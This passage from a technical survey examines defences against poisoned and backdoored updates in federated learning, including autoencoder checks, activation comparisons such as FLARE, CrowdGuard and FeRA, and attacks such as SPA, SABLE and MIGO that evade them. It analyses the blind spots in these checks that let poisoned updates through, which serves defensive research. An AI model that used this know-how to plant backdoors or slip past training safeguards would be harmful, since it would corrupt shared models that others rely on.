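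Lee and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against FLGuard, in which the attacker had the trained encoders. Even when the attacker could also read every honest update, accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 2.9 percentage points on the four datasets, compared with training without an attack. This is stronger evidence than most learned checks have, although it does not cover backdoors.

FLGuard's two-way split is vulnerable to the decoys that Nguyen and colleagues described, unless the second clustering separates the attackers differently. The split also removes at least one client even when a round has no attackers, but this seems to do little harm in practice, since accuracy without an attack stayed within 1 percentage point of plain averaging.

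### Compressing a heat map instead

*GradCAM-AE* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the autoencoder heat maps instead of the updates themselves. The server runs one test image through each client's updated model and maps the parts of the image that most influenced the model's answer. It then looks for unusual heat maps. This overlaps with checks that compare activations on probe data, but the final decision still depends on the autoencoder's rebuilding error.

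The heat maps come from an existing method called GradCAM. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a set of grids $A^1, \dots, A^n$, each of which records where in the image the network found a certain feature. GradCAM measures how strongly the score for a class depends on each grid, averages this over all positions to get a weight $\alpha_m$, and computes

$$L = \max\Big(0, \sum_m \alpha_m A^m\Big)$$

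In each round, the server trains an autoencoder on the heat maps of all clients, including the malicious ones. It flags a client if the error for its map exceeds the average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. In two of every three rounds, the server leaves out all flagged clients. In the third, it leaves out only the clients it flagged at least twice in those three rounds.

The main tests had 18 honest clients and two malicious ones. The attacker could read honest updates and kept its own within a limited distance of the shared model. Zheng and colleagues also applied Krum to the heat maps, which helps to show how much the autoencoder adds. With ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs, the shares of malicious clients detected were:

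| Dataset | Multi-Krum on updates | Krum on heat maps | GradCAM-AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even data | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven data | 8.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, even data | 4.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, uneven data | 4.5% | 55% | 100% |

Most of the improvement over Multi-Krum came from using heat maps at all, and the autoencoder added the rest. GradCAM-AE also produced few false positives. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, 94.3% of the clients it flagged were malicious. It still caught 95.5% of attackers when they changed only 20% of the model's parameters. When the data was extremely uneven, the model's accuracy was 60%, compared with 83% at the moderate setting used in the main tests.

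The autoencoder trains on the malicious maps too, so it isn't obvious why this check should work. Its hidden layer has 128 units, and even a linear autoencoder with 20 could reconstruct a round's 20 maps perfectly. Zheng and colleagues argue that 200 training passes make 4,000 maps and so prevent overfitting, but these are the same 20 maps repeated. More likely, the autoencoder learns the pattern shared by 18 maps faster than the pattern of the other two, and training ends before it has fully learned the second. If so, the check depends on the attackers being few and on when training stops.

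The threshold also becomes harder to set as attackers become more numerous, because they raise both the average and the standard deviation. If a share $p$ of clients all have the same high error and the rest all have the same low one, the high errors lie exactly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

standard deviations above the average, however large they are. That is 3 for two attackers among 20 but only 1.22 for eight. A server that expects eight attackers therefore has to flag clients at about one standard deviation. If honest errors follow a normal distribution, it would then flag 16% of honest clients in a round without an attack. Zheng and colleagues did test eight attackers among 20 and report that the model's accuracy was never more than 7.6 percentage points away from its level with two. The gap reached 65.2 points with Krum on heat maps.

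None of the attacks were designed to account for the heat maps, so the results provide little evidence about how the check would perform against an adaptive attack. Zheng and colleagues leave backdoors to future work but expect them to produce unusual heat maps too. That seems doubtful when the test image does not contain the trigger, because a backdoored model is meant to behave normally on such images.

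### What a short code leaves out

Compression creates a blind spot, and for a linear encoder its size is easy to calculate. Suppose the encoder turns an update of 1,000,000 numbers into a code of 32. It is then a matrix $E$ with 32 rows and 1,000,000 columns. If $Ev = 0$ for some vector $v$, adding $v$ to an update has no effect on the code:

$$E(u + v) = Eu + Ev = Eu$$

A matrix with 32 rows can respond to at most 32 independent directions, so at least $1{,}000{,}000 - 32 = 999{,}968$ independent directions leave the code unchanged. A change of any size along any combination of these directions also leaves it unchanged, so a test that uses only the code cannot detect the change.

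A test on the rebuilding error can, but only in a limited way. Write $r = u - DEu$ for the part of the original update that the decoder fails to rebuild. The code has not changed, so the decoder produces the same output as before, and the squared error becomes

$$\|u + v - DEu\|^2 = \|r\|^2 + 2\,r \cdot v + \|v\|^2$$

The middle term is close to zero for almost any $v$ chosen without regard to $r$, because two unrelated directions in a million dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. For these directions, the learned check therefore measures only the length of $v$ and cannot distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one of the same length.

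In the toy model, $(2.2, 4.6)$ and $(3.8, 3.4)$ both have an error of 1 and the same code as the honest update, 5. They differ from the honest update in opposite directions, but the server cannot tell which is worse.

This check is still better than clipping because the server can base its threshold on the part of honest updates that the autoencoder cannot rebuild, which may be much shorter than the whole update. Suppose that honest updates have length 1 and the code captures 99% of their squared length. An attacker who copies the captured part of an honest update can then replace only the remainder, which has length 0.1. If the code captures 60%, the remainder has length 0.63. The blind spot therefore matters less when honest updates are easy to compress, and uneven data makes them harder to compress.

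The worst case for this check is when honest values vary independently in every parameter. No code of 32 numbers can then capture more than a tiny part of the variation, so nearly all of it ends up in the rebuilding error. The shift of one standard deviation in every parameter has about the same length as this variation, which is also why it passes Krum. If the autoencoder trained only on honest updates, its code will probably miss nearly all of the shift, and the malicious update will have about the same error as an honest one.

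Some directions in the blind spot are harmless. If a harmful direction is unrelated to the 32 that the encoder measures, the code will capture on average only 32 millionths of its squared length. An encoder does better if poisoning disturbs the same patterns that honest updates follow. Experiments have to establish whether this happens, because the autoencoder is trained without any information about harm.

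Real encoders are usually non-linear, but much of the argument still applies. Many begin with a layer that computes weighted sums of all the inputs and then applies a non-linear function to them. If the update has a million entries and that layer has 1,000 units, the update can change in at least 999,000 independent directions without changing any of the sums. Later layers cannot recover what the first one discarded, so changes in these directions have no effect on the encoder's output, even though the network is non-linear.

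If the first layer is as wide as the input, the argument holds only for small changes. Near any update, a smooth encoder behaves approximately like a matrix with 32 rows, so a small step in any of at least 999,968 directions again barely changes the code. These directions can differ from one update to another, and a long step in a straight line may change the code a lot. To move far without changing the code much, an attacker would have to follow a curved path, which generally requires knowing the encoder or having a good copy of it.

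Any continuous encoder also gives some widely separated updates the same code. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, for every update $h$ and every distance $R$, there is a vector $p$ of length $R$ such that $h + p$ and $h - p$ have the same 32-number code. That code may still differ from the codes of honest updates, so a check that uses a non-linear encoder may reject both.

Some learned checks select a subset of the parameters before encoding, so a change confined to the parameters left out cannot affect the score. Li and colleagues sample the parameters at random. In a model with a million parameters, each of FLGuard's filters would keep about 0.3% of them. FLGuard's first filter is somewhat less likely to miss a large change made by only some of the clients, because such a change increases the variation in the affected parameters, which makes the filter more likely to keep them.

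### Two proposals from 2026

*SecureDML* (Archa and Kartheeban, 2026) combines an autoencoder with encryption and SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input feature contributed to a model's output. Archa and Kartheeban list detecting malicious client updates among their main contributions and argue that learning "latent update behavior" catches attacks that Krum misses. But in their description of the method, the autoencoder looks for anomalies in the input data, and clients send processed data to the system. In ordinary federated learning the server never receives that data, so it could not run this check.

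*SecureDML* is weak evidence for autoencoder checks on updates. It does not specify the autoencoder's architecture or threshold value. The experiments used CIFAR-100 images and news articles, with 30% of clients malicious, and 7,000 of the 10,000 selected samples were poisoned. If the autoencoder trained on that mixture, it would have learned mostly from poisoned examples. The detection results appear only in charts, and the comparison with Krum and plain averaging counts "verification failures", which do not measure how many poisoned updates got through. The encryption protects updates on their way to the server, but a malicious client can encrypt a poisoned update too.

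Semantic Guard is an independent developer's proposed check for DiLoCo, a method for training language models on distant machines that exchange updates only occasionally. The check uses an encoder to convert each machine's update into a code of 32 numbers, which the developer calls "semantic atoms", and uses the code to decide whether to accept the update. The developer reports that when 40% of the machines were malicious, accuracy was about 50% without the check and 98% with it. The announcements of these results omit the model, the dataset, the attack, how the developer trained the encoder and how many honest updates the check rejected. The 50% accuracy could mean random guessing between two classes or serious but partial damage to a harder task. The developer also says the check validates an update's intent, which a code of 32 numbers cannot reveal. If the encoder is linear and the model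 has a million parameters, the check has the same blind spot as the one calculated above.

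## Learned checks that compare what the updated models represent

A server can run each client's updated model on some inputs and compare the models' hidden-layer activations. This gives it information about what the parameters do, which an autoencoder trained on updates does not learn. Backdoors are the main difficulty, because the server does not know the trigger and its inputs seldom contain it.

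### From updates to activations

Most of these checks use the same probe data for every client. The server compares the activations of each client's model with those of the other clients' models or the shared model, and rejects or gives less weight to clients whose activations are abnormal.

Two updates that are close as vectors can produce very different activations. Suppose a hidden unit multiplies each pixel by its own weight and adds up the results, and that 100 pixels have a value of 1 in every picture of the digit 7 and 0 in every picture of the digit 1. If a client adds 0.01 to the weights of those 100 pixels, the unit's activation rises by 1 on every 7 and stays the same on every 1. The change to the weights has a length of only $\sqrt{100} \times 0.01 = 0.1$.

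Another client could make a change of length 5 to the weights of the corner pixels without affecting any activation, because those pixels are dark in every picture. A distance check would give this client a far worse score than the first, although only the first client's model treats one digit differently.

### FLARE and maximum mean discrepancy

*FLARE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) records activations at the next-to-last layer, just before the network converts them into class probabilities. This layer has 128 units in the paper's models, and the server has ten clean probe images, all from one class. Each client's model therefore produces ten points in a 128-dimensional space.

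The server compares two clients' sets of points, $R_i$ and $R_j$, with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For $m$ probe images, its simplest form is

$$\text{MMD}(R_i, R_j) = \frac{1}{m^2}\left[\sum_{a, a' \in R_i} k(a, a') + \sum_{b, b' \in R_j} k(b, b') - 2\sum_{a \in R_i}\sum_{b \in R_j} k(a, b)\right]$$

The function $k$ measures the similarity of two points. It is 1 if they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, along a Gaussian curve. MMD thus adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. It is zero when the sets are identical. (Wang and colleagues leave out each point's similarity to itself, which rescales and shifts all the scores equally and so does not affect their ranking.)

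For example, take a layer with one unit, two probe images and $k(a, b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. If one model has activations of 0 and 1 and another has 2 and 3, their MMD is 1.16. A third model with activations of 0.5 and 0.5 has the same average as the first, but their MMD is 0.04 rather than 0, because MMD also depends on differences in spread.

The check depends heavily on the choice of probes. In the example with the hidden unit, ten pictures of a 1 would not reveal that a client had changed how its model treats 7s. Including both digits would help, but MMD ignores which image produced which point. If a model exactly swapped the activations of the 1s and the 7s, the set of points would stay the same, and so would the score.

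FLARE then converts the discrepancies into trust scores. The server finds the half of the clients closest to each client, and counts how often each client $i$ appears among the others' neighbours. Call this count $c_i$. The client's weight in the average is

$$S_i = \frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_k e^{c_k}}$$

If one of ten clients is malicious, nobody selects it, and the honest clients share the selections evenly, its weight is about 0.04%.

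Wang and colleagues count how often each client is selected instead of averaging its discrepancies, because colluding attackers can lower their averages by making their activations nearly identical. If three of ten clients collude this way, each attacker gets two selections, both from its accomplices, while each honest client gets about six. The three attackers together then have about 0.6% of the weight.

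Because the weights are exponential, a client that appears among the others' neighbours four times gets only 1/55 of the weight of one that appears eight times. FLARE may therefore give an honest client with unusual data almost as little weight as an attacker.

### How FLARE performed

Wang and colleagues ran their main backdoor tests with ten clients, one of them malicious, and evenly distributed data. They tested two attacks, with natural triggers such as stripes on clothing, on each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and tissue images from colorectal cancer. FLARE reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all six tests, compared with 0% to 40% under FLTrust and 52% to 100% under Krum. FLARE also withstood untargeted attacks by three of the ten clients. On the tissue images, its accuracy was at least 76.4%, compared with 78.2% without an attack, while FLTrust's accuracy fell to about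 11%.

With uneven data on Fashion-MNIST, the two backdoor attacks succeeded 1.6% and 5.0% of the time. The data was only mildly uneven, however. A later journal version of *FLARE*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, reports that every client had examples of at least eight of the ten classes, so the result provides little evidence about clients that have only one or two classes.

FLARE became less effective when about 30% of clients were malicious, although in theory it should work with any honest majority. The journal version attributes this to random sampling, because attackers may outnumber honest clients in some rounds if the server picks 10 of 50 clients and 15 of the 50 are malicious. The chance of this is about 3% in each round and 46% for at least one of 20 rounds, so the explanation is plausible. However, the experiment's label gives a total of 20 clients, which would make malicious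 majorities rarer.

Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which penalised the malicious model during training if its activations differed from the honest average. The malicious client's trust score fell below average in 18 of 20 rounds, and the backdoor did not work in the other two either. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one adaptive attack.

### When no probe contains the trigger

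*FLARE* includes a proof that seems to justify checking activations. Write $r$ and $r'$ for two models' next-to-last activations on the same input, $q$ and $q'$ for their class probabilities, and $\Omega$ for the weights of the last layer. Then

$$\|q - q'\| \le \|\Omega\|\,\|r - r'\|$$

Two models with nearly the same activations on an input must give nearly the same answer on it. But the server can compare activations only on inputs it has run, so if none of its probes contain a trigger, the comparison can't show whether the models would answer differently on a picture that has one.

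Suppose a server has 50 clean probe images, and a client adds a backdoor to an otherwise honest update. The backdoor relies on a hidden unit whose activation stays at zero unless the trigger is present. On all 50 images, the model has the same activations it would have had without the backdoor. Because the two sets of activations are identical, all three averages in the MMD formula equal the same number $s$, and the discrepancy is $s + s - 2s = 0$. The discrepancy would still be zero with 50,000 clean images.

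A rare natural trigger is unlikely to appear among the probes by chance. For example, 50 pictures chosen at random from CIFAR-10's 60,000 include at least one of its 30 green cars only about 2.5% of the time. If one did appear, it would contribute one point out of 50.

The proof also assumes that both models have the same last layer. Wang and colleagues argue that the last layers should be very similar because all clients start from the same model and train for only a few steps. This is reasonable for honest clients, but a malicious client can submit any weights. If it changes only the last layer, the model's answers can change while the activations FLARE records stay the same. Lyu and colleagues compare several hidden layers with the same discrepancy measure, but this does not detect such a change if the comparison leaves out the output layer.

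*Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (2022) tries to avoid relying on fixed probes. The server splits the clients' models into two groups and generates inputs that increase the difference between the groups' predictions. If one of these inputs resembles the trigger, the backdoored models should stand out. But the search may not find such an input, and honest models trained on different data also disagree on some inputs. The paper speculates that poisoning causes deeper disagreements than uneven data does.

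### Why real backdoors often show up anyway

A hidden unit that responds only to the trigger is possible, but ordinary training does not usually produce one, because a client that trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples adjusts many parameters at once, and clean inputs use most of the same parameters. In the journal version of *FLARE*, three of ten clients trained an object detector to label civilian cars as military if they had a certain mark. The server probed the models with five pictures of tanks. With FLARE, the model correctly labelled all four marked cars that the paper shows, although four pictures are a very small test.

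Training on many poisoned examples also makes the attacker's chosen label more likely on inputs of every kind, because all the poisoned examples have that label (*DeepSight*, Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a ten-class model gives each class a probability of 0.1 on a meaningless input. If poisoned training adds 0.5 to the target class's score before the model converts scores into probabilities, the target's probability rises to 0.155 and each of the others falls to 0.094.

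In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) argue that an attacker can keep the final answers on clean inputs the same but must change some neurons in the deeper layers. They add that hiding the change in every layer would weaken the backdoor. These claims describe what training tends to do, and the example with 50 probes shows that they cannot hold for every possible model. How well the checks work therefore depends on how much an attacker loses by keeping clean activations normal.

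### Random inputs and clients' own data

DeepSight's server has no data, so it runs random numbers through the models. The answers are meaningless, but a general shift towards one label still shows. For each client $k$ and class $i$, the server divides the updated model's probability by the shared model's and averages over $N = 20{,}000$ random inputs:

$$D_{k,i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{f_i(x_n; w_k)}{f_i(x_n; w_t)}$$

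In the ten-class example, this ratio would be 1.55 for the target class and 0.94 for the others.

An honest client whose pictures mostly belong to one class would produce a similar pattern. DeepSight therefore uses the ratios only to help group clients that seem to have trained on similar data. It decides which groups are malicious with a statistical check on the last layer. The server measures how much each update changed the parameters for each class, then counts the classes whose change is more than a tiny fraction of the largest. It labels a client suspicious if this count is less than half the median count, because backdoor training concentrates on few labels. The server rejects every group with enough suspicious clients and clips the remaining updates.

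Clipping is meant to keep the attacker from strengthening a weak backdoor by scaling the update. The attacker must then either train on a lot of poisoned data, which makes the concentration on one label visible, or train on less and get a weaker backdoor. In a test with network-traffic data, 70 honest models had much higher counts than 30 poisoned ones. Rieger and colleagues report that DeepSight stopped the attacks they tried with a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy. However, an honest client whose data covers only a few classes could also have a low count, and grouping protects it only if its group includes enough clients with normal counts.

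CrowdGuard uses real data without collecting it on the server. The server sends each client's model to the other clients, which run it on their own examples inside secure hardware that hides the model from them. Each client then does the following:

1. It measures how far every model's activations are from the shared model's, layer by layer and class by class, with both Euclidean and cosine distance.
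2. It divides these distances by the corresponding distances for its own model, subtracts 1 and squares the result, keeping the sign.
3. It condenses the results into one number per model and runs several statistical tests for signs of a separate group or outliers.
4. If a test is positive, it splits the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and repeats the tests.
5. It votes on which models to accept.

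Squaring exaggerates large differences. If a client's own model moved an activation by 2, and two other models moved it by 3 and 6, the ratios are 1.5 and 3. Squaring their differences from 1 gives 0.25 and 4. The check includes every layer because an attacker could otherwise put the backdoor in an unchecked layer.

Malicious clients can lie in their votes or supply false data. The server therefore clusters the votes, discards the smaller cluster and takes the majority vote of the rest, which again assumes that most clients are honest. Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard caught every poisoned model and rejected no benign ones across a wide range of tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other datasets, including tests with uneven data.

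CrowdGuard's main advantage with uneven data is that some clients are likely to have examples of whatever an unusual honest client trained on. But honest clients rarely have examples with the trigger, so CrowdGuard also depends on the backdoor changing the model's activations on clean examples.

### Activations that vary too little

FLARE gives low scores to models whose activations are far from the others'. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) proposes FeRA, which instead checks partly for activations that changed too uniformly across images. The server runs 64 probe images through the shared model and each client's model, and takes the difference between the two models' next-to-last-layer activations for each image. It then computes the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of these differences, which is their variance in the direction where they vary most between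 images.

This variance is zero if an update moves the activations of all 64 images by the same amount in the same direction, however large the movement, and higher if it affects cats and lorries differently. Obioma and colleagues found that the five largest eigenvalues were on average 68% lower for backdoored models than for honest ones. They attribute this to the model having to send all triggered inputs to the same small region of the latent space. The general shift towards the target label described in *DeepSight* might also contribute, since it would affect all the probes in much the same way.

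FeRA flags a client only if it is in the lower half for a score that combines variance with the overall size of the change, in the lower half for cosine similarity to the shared model, and in the top 40% for similarity to another client. If these three measures were independent, about 10% of honest clients would meet all three conditions in a round without attackers. The server reduces flagged updates to a tenth of their size instead of discarding them, which limits the harm from flagging honest clients.

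A second filter flags clients whose variance is far above the median. Obioma and colleagues describe it as a test for inflated parameters, but their formula uses the same eigenvalue of the activation changes. Anticipate, an attack that accounts for later honest updates, produces more varied activations. Its success rate was 95.5% with the first filter alone, slightly higher than with no defence, and 1.8% with both filters. An update whose activations vary slightly more than the typical client's would pass both.

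In FeRA's main test, 10% of 100 clients were malicious, ten clients took part in each round, and the CIFAR-10 data was evenly distributed. FeRA reduced the average success rate of six backdoor attacks from 92.8% to 2.2%, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. With moderately uneven data, the average over eight attacks was 1.7%. It rose to 7.6% when the data was extremely uneven, and the most successful attack reached 18.7%.

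DeepSight did much worse in the main test, with an average attack success rate of 48.6%. But Obioma and colleagues may not have tested it in its original form. They describe DeepSight as clustering covariance matrices of representations, whereas the original method, by Rieger and colleagues, clusters clients by their output ratios, last-layer changes and the cosine distances between their updates.

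### Checks without probe images, and frozen networks

*PenTiDef* (Phan, Nghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that FedCC compares the next-to-last layer of each client's model with that of the shared model, then splits the clients into clusters. FedCC does not use probe data, so the comparison presumably uses the layer's parameters, which would make it closer to a statistical check than its terminology suggests.

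The similarity measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For two matrices $X$ and $Y$ whose columns have an average of zero, its usual linear form is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 for matching representations, and it stays at 1 if one of them is rotated, uniformly rescaled or has its columns reordered. This is useful for comparing networks trained separately, because they may learn the same features in a different order. It is less suitable for clients that all start from the same model. If a client exchanges two hidden units but leaves the last layer alone, CKA is still 1, although the last layer now multiplies each activation by the weight meant for the other.

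Phan and colleagues consider FedCC unreliable on uneven data because the next-to-last layer varies too much between honest clients. Their defence compresses the representations with an autoencoder before applying CKA and clustering. They report better detection than FedCC on two network traffic datasets, with up to eight malicious clients among 20. Compression may remove some of this variation between honest clients, but it can also remove signs of an attack.

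FedRACE is for systems in which clients train only a small part of the network. A pretrained image model such as CLIP, whose parameters stay fixed, converts each picture into features. Clients train a projection layer, which moves examples of the same class closer together, and a small classifier on top. The fixed part has the same activations for every client, so comparing them would not help detect poisoned updates.

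Du and colleagues run representations of each class through the clients' classifiers and compute a deviance score from the predicted probabilities. The score is based on $-2\log\hat{y}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the probability the classifier gives to a class. This quantity is 0.21 for a probability of 0.9 and 5.99 for a probability of 0.05, so a classifier that has come to give a class a low probability gets a high score. The server ranks the scores, picks a threshold that minimises a bound on the expected mistakes, and repeats this for several random subsets. It rejects clients flagged in more than half of the subsets.

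FedRACE reached 76% to 77% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 56% to 57% on pictures of 101 kinds of food. Attack success rates reached 40% under two of the competing defences.

Freezing most of the network also restricts the attacker. A trigger cannot work if it does not change the pretrained model's features, because a malicious client can only alter the part of the network that comes after them. But many triggers, including natural ones such as a car's colour, probably affect those features. Representations of ordinary classes would not contain the trigger, so FedRACE can also miss a backdoor that leaves predictions for those classes unchanged.

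### Probe data and computing time

The checks differ greatly in how many inputs they run through each client's model. The figure for CrowdGuard assumes that the clients split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among themselves and that all of them take part.

| Check | Inputs per client model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 10 | Clean images on the server |
| FeRA | 64 | Clean images on the server |
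| DeepSight | 60,000 (three sets of 20,000) | Random numbers |
| CrowdGuard | 50,000 | Clients' own images |

FLARE still worked with seven images, but a server designed to avoid collecting private data may not have even that many. Wang and colleagues suggest that a trusted client could donate some, or that the server could search for similar public images. Obioma and colleagues tested the second idea with 64 CIFAR-100 pictures as probes for a CIFAR-10 model. Compared with CIFAR-10 probes, these raised the success rate of one attack from 1.4% to 3.6% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 87.3% to 84.5%. That is a fairly small loss, although both collections consist of small photographs of everyday things.

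FLARE took 3.2 seconds per round for ten clients and 28.3 seconds for 50. The time needed to run the probes grows in proportion to the number of clients, but the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of that number. If both measured times fit this pattern exactly, 1,000 clients would take about 1.8 hours per round on the same computer. A server could compare each model only with the shared one, as FeRA does for its activation measurements, but this would not show which clients resemble each other.

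Clients running CrowdGuard needed an average of 29.5 seconds to examine 20 models. Data transfer may be a bigger obstacle. ResNet-18 has 11 million parameters, which take up about 44 megabytes. With 20 clients and a network of that size, each client would have to download more than 800 megabytes of other clients' models every round. Hospitals could manage that, and Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard mainly for such institutions, but it would be impractical for most phones.

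## Poisoned updates that pass learned checks

FLARE and CrowdGuard work only if poisoning changes a model's hidden activations in ways that honest training does not. Researchers had earlier relied on a similar idea in centralised training, where one party trains a model on data that may contain poisoned examples. A backdoored model usually gives the poisoned examples of a class different activations from the clean ones, so the two form separate clusters. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this the latent separability assumption and show that it can fail.

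### Clusters that merge

A detector based on this assumption trains a model on the suspect data and examines the activations of all the examples with a given label. If they split into two clusters, it removes the one that appears poisoned, and the defender trains the model again. Qi and colleagues tried four such detectors on CIFAR-10, against six existing backdoor attacks and two adaptive attacks of their own. Each attack used 150 images that carried both the trigger and the attacker's label. The detectors removed these shares of them:

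| Detector | Six older attacks | Adaptive attack, blended trigger | Adaptive attack, patch trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 53.8% to 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% to 100% | 6.9% | 0% |

SPECTRE was clearly the best of the four defenses. After it cleaned the data, the six older backdoors worked on at most 7.7% of triggered images, but the two adaptive ones still worked on 69.0% and 94.8%.

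In most backdoor attacks, every triggered training image has the attacker's label, so the model can learn to respond to the trigger regardless of the rest of the picture. The adaptive attacks also include triggered images with correct labels. The model then has to use the picture's ordinary features as well as the trigger, and the activations of poisoned and clean images mix. A linear classifier trained on labels marking which images were poisoned still found a difference, and the attacks became considerably easier to detect when they used 1,000 poisoned images.

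This result does not carry over directly to federated learning. The four detectors compare examples within one model, and the data they examine includes the triggered images. A federated server normally has no triggered images, but it can compare a suspicious model with models from honest clients. The attacker's control over training also differs. Qi and colleagues let the attacker supply only data, and they note that attackers who control the training had already made poisoned and clean activations indistinguishable. A malicious client controls its own training, but the server then averages its model with those of the other clients.

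### SPA, SABLE and MIGO

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, apply a similar idea to federated learning. Their malicious client trains its model to give triggered images nearly the same features as real images of the target class. It also keeps the features of clean images close to those that the shared model produces. The experiments had 100 clients, one of them malicious, and the server picked ten per round, so the malicious client took part in about ten of the attack's 100 rounds. The backdoor worked on 98.3% to 100% of triggered images across six defences and three image datasets.

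None of the six defences compares hidden activations. Multi-Krum, FoolsGold, FLAME and RFLBAT are statistical, and RFLBAT projects updates onto a few dimensions before comparing them. DeepSight relies on outputs and the last layer. BackdoorIndicator tests how each model handles an extra task built from unfamiliar inputs. SPA might also pass FLARE or CrowdGuard, since it limits how much the features of clean images change, but these experiments provide no direct evidence of that.

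The success rates may also overstate the effect of the poisoned updates. SPA's trigger is a pattern that already pushes the shared model towards the target class, which Zhu and colleagues describe as an inherent weakness of the model. Such a pattern might fool a model that had never received a poisoned update. Under Multi-Krum, an older attack that also optimises its trigger succeeded at least 94.8% of the time, while four attacks without optimised triggers never reached 1%. Optimised triggers may lead to less conspicuous updates, or Multi-Krum may have rejected the updates and the trigger worked without them.

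In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) use triggers that could appear in real photographs. Their attack, SABLE, makes a hair-colour classifier classify people in sunglasses as having black hair, or a traffic-sign classifier misread a stop sign with a small blue hat above it. With two of the eight clients malicious, the attack succeeded between 78.1% and 99.4% of the time against the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and FilterFL, a defence that tries to isolate what each update adds to the model's knowledge. FLAME limited the success rate to 59.8% in one hair-colour test, but the rate reached 99.4% on traffic signs.

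These defences do not compare hidden activations between clients either, and SABLE does little to disguise its effect on those activations. It trains the model to separate the features of a person in sunglasses from those of the same person without them, while keeping the model's parameters close to the shared ones. A server whose probe images happened to include people in sunglasses might detect the attack. SABLE is good evidence that natural triggers can pass statistical checks, but little evidence about whether they can pass learned ones. Herath and colleagues themselves call for defences that examine representations.

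Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, did test a check on hidden activations, CrowdGuard, along with nine other defences. The attack, MIGO, makes many small changes over 300 rounds and tries to keep each malicious update within the range of the honest ones. Three of the ten clients in every round were malicious. They tried to plant three backdoors in a CIFAR-10 model:

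- label all dogs as trucks;
- label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, although almost no honest client has pictures of them;
- label dogs as cats, in a model whose honest clients have no pictures of dogs at all.

The table gives the highest backdoor accuracy during each run. The last column shows what remained of the first backdoor 600 rounds after the attack ended.

| Defence | Dogs as trucks | Southwest planes | Unseen dogs as cats | Dogs as trucks, 600 rounds later |
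|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdGuard | 96.0% | 100% | 97.3% | 27.9% |
| DeepSight | 71.6% | 98.5% | 90.8% | 7.4% |
| FLShield | 81.8% | 98.5% | 93.2% | 0% |
| Multi-Krum | 80.6% | 98.0% | 91.4% | 8.2% |
| FLAME | 88.6% | 99.0% | 90.8% | 13.1% |
| Five others | 90.4% to 97.0% | 99.0% to 100% | 96.5% to 97.9% | 14.4% to 59.8% |

MIGO exceeded 90% against all ten defences with two of the three backdoors. The result for unseen dogs overstates the attack's effect, because a model never trained on dogs will classify many of them as cats even without an attack. Neves reports that some backdoors of this type were already above 60% when the attack began.

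CrowdGuard's failure on the dogs labelled as trucks is the most important result here for learned checks. The honest clients ran every model on their own correctly labelled pictures of dogs, so the failure cannot be put down to the usual cause, a lack of probes containing the trigger. Neves attributes it to uneven data, which makes honest models differ so much that a slightly poisoned one does not stand out. CrowdGuard had made no mistakes in its designers' own tests, which also included uneven data. The small size of MIGO's changes probably explains much of the difference, although this is only one set of experiments.

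### Honest training on mislabelled rare data

The backdoor with the Southwest planes comes from *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020). The attacker collects natural but rare inputs, such as pictures of one airline's planes, and gives them the wrong label. In the simplest version, the attacker's client then follows the server's training procedure exactly.

An honest client can send the same update as an attacker. Suppose the model gives a picture of a plane a probability of 0.8 for "aeroplane" and 0.1 for "truck", and an attacker labels it "truck". The differences between probability and label, which determine the last layer's gradients, are 0.8 for "aeroplane" and −0.9 for "truck". If an honest client has a picture of an odd-looking truck and the model gives it the same probabilities, the correct label produces the same two differences, even though it corrects a mistake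 instead of introducing one.

The remaining difference is in the pictures, and sometimes the pictures match too. In another test, the attacker labelled 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. Many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke, which makes it resemble a 7, so an honest client could also have pictures that look like 7s with the label "1". If two clients had the same pictures and labels and trained in the same way, their updates would be identical, and no check on the updates or the resulting models could tell the clients apart. The server would have to know which label was right, and it can't learn that from the update.

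In practice, rare data often leaves traces in an update. The simplest version of the attack passed norm clipping and a defence based on the geometric median, but failed against Krum and Multi-Krum on images because training on the rare pictures moved the model unusually far. A version that limited this distance passed all five defences in the study. The attack weakened when honest clients had correctly labelled pictures of the same kind, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of those pictures. Wang and colleagues did not test any check on hidden activations, but Neves's result for CrowdGuard used pictures of the same airline's planes.

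### What the hardness theorems cover

Adversarial examples are inputs that a model misclassifies after a tiny change. *Attack of the Tails* proves that if a network has them for a set of rare inputs, then under certain conditions an attacker can backdoor it by changing the weights of a single layer. The backdoor makes the network misclassify the rare inputs without changing its answers on a given set of clean inputs.

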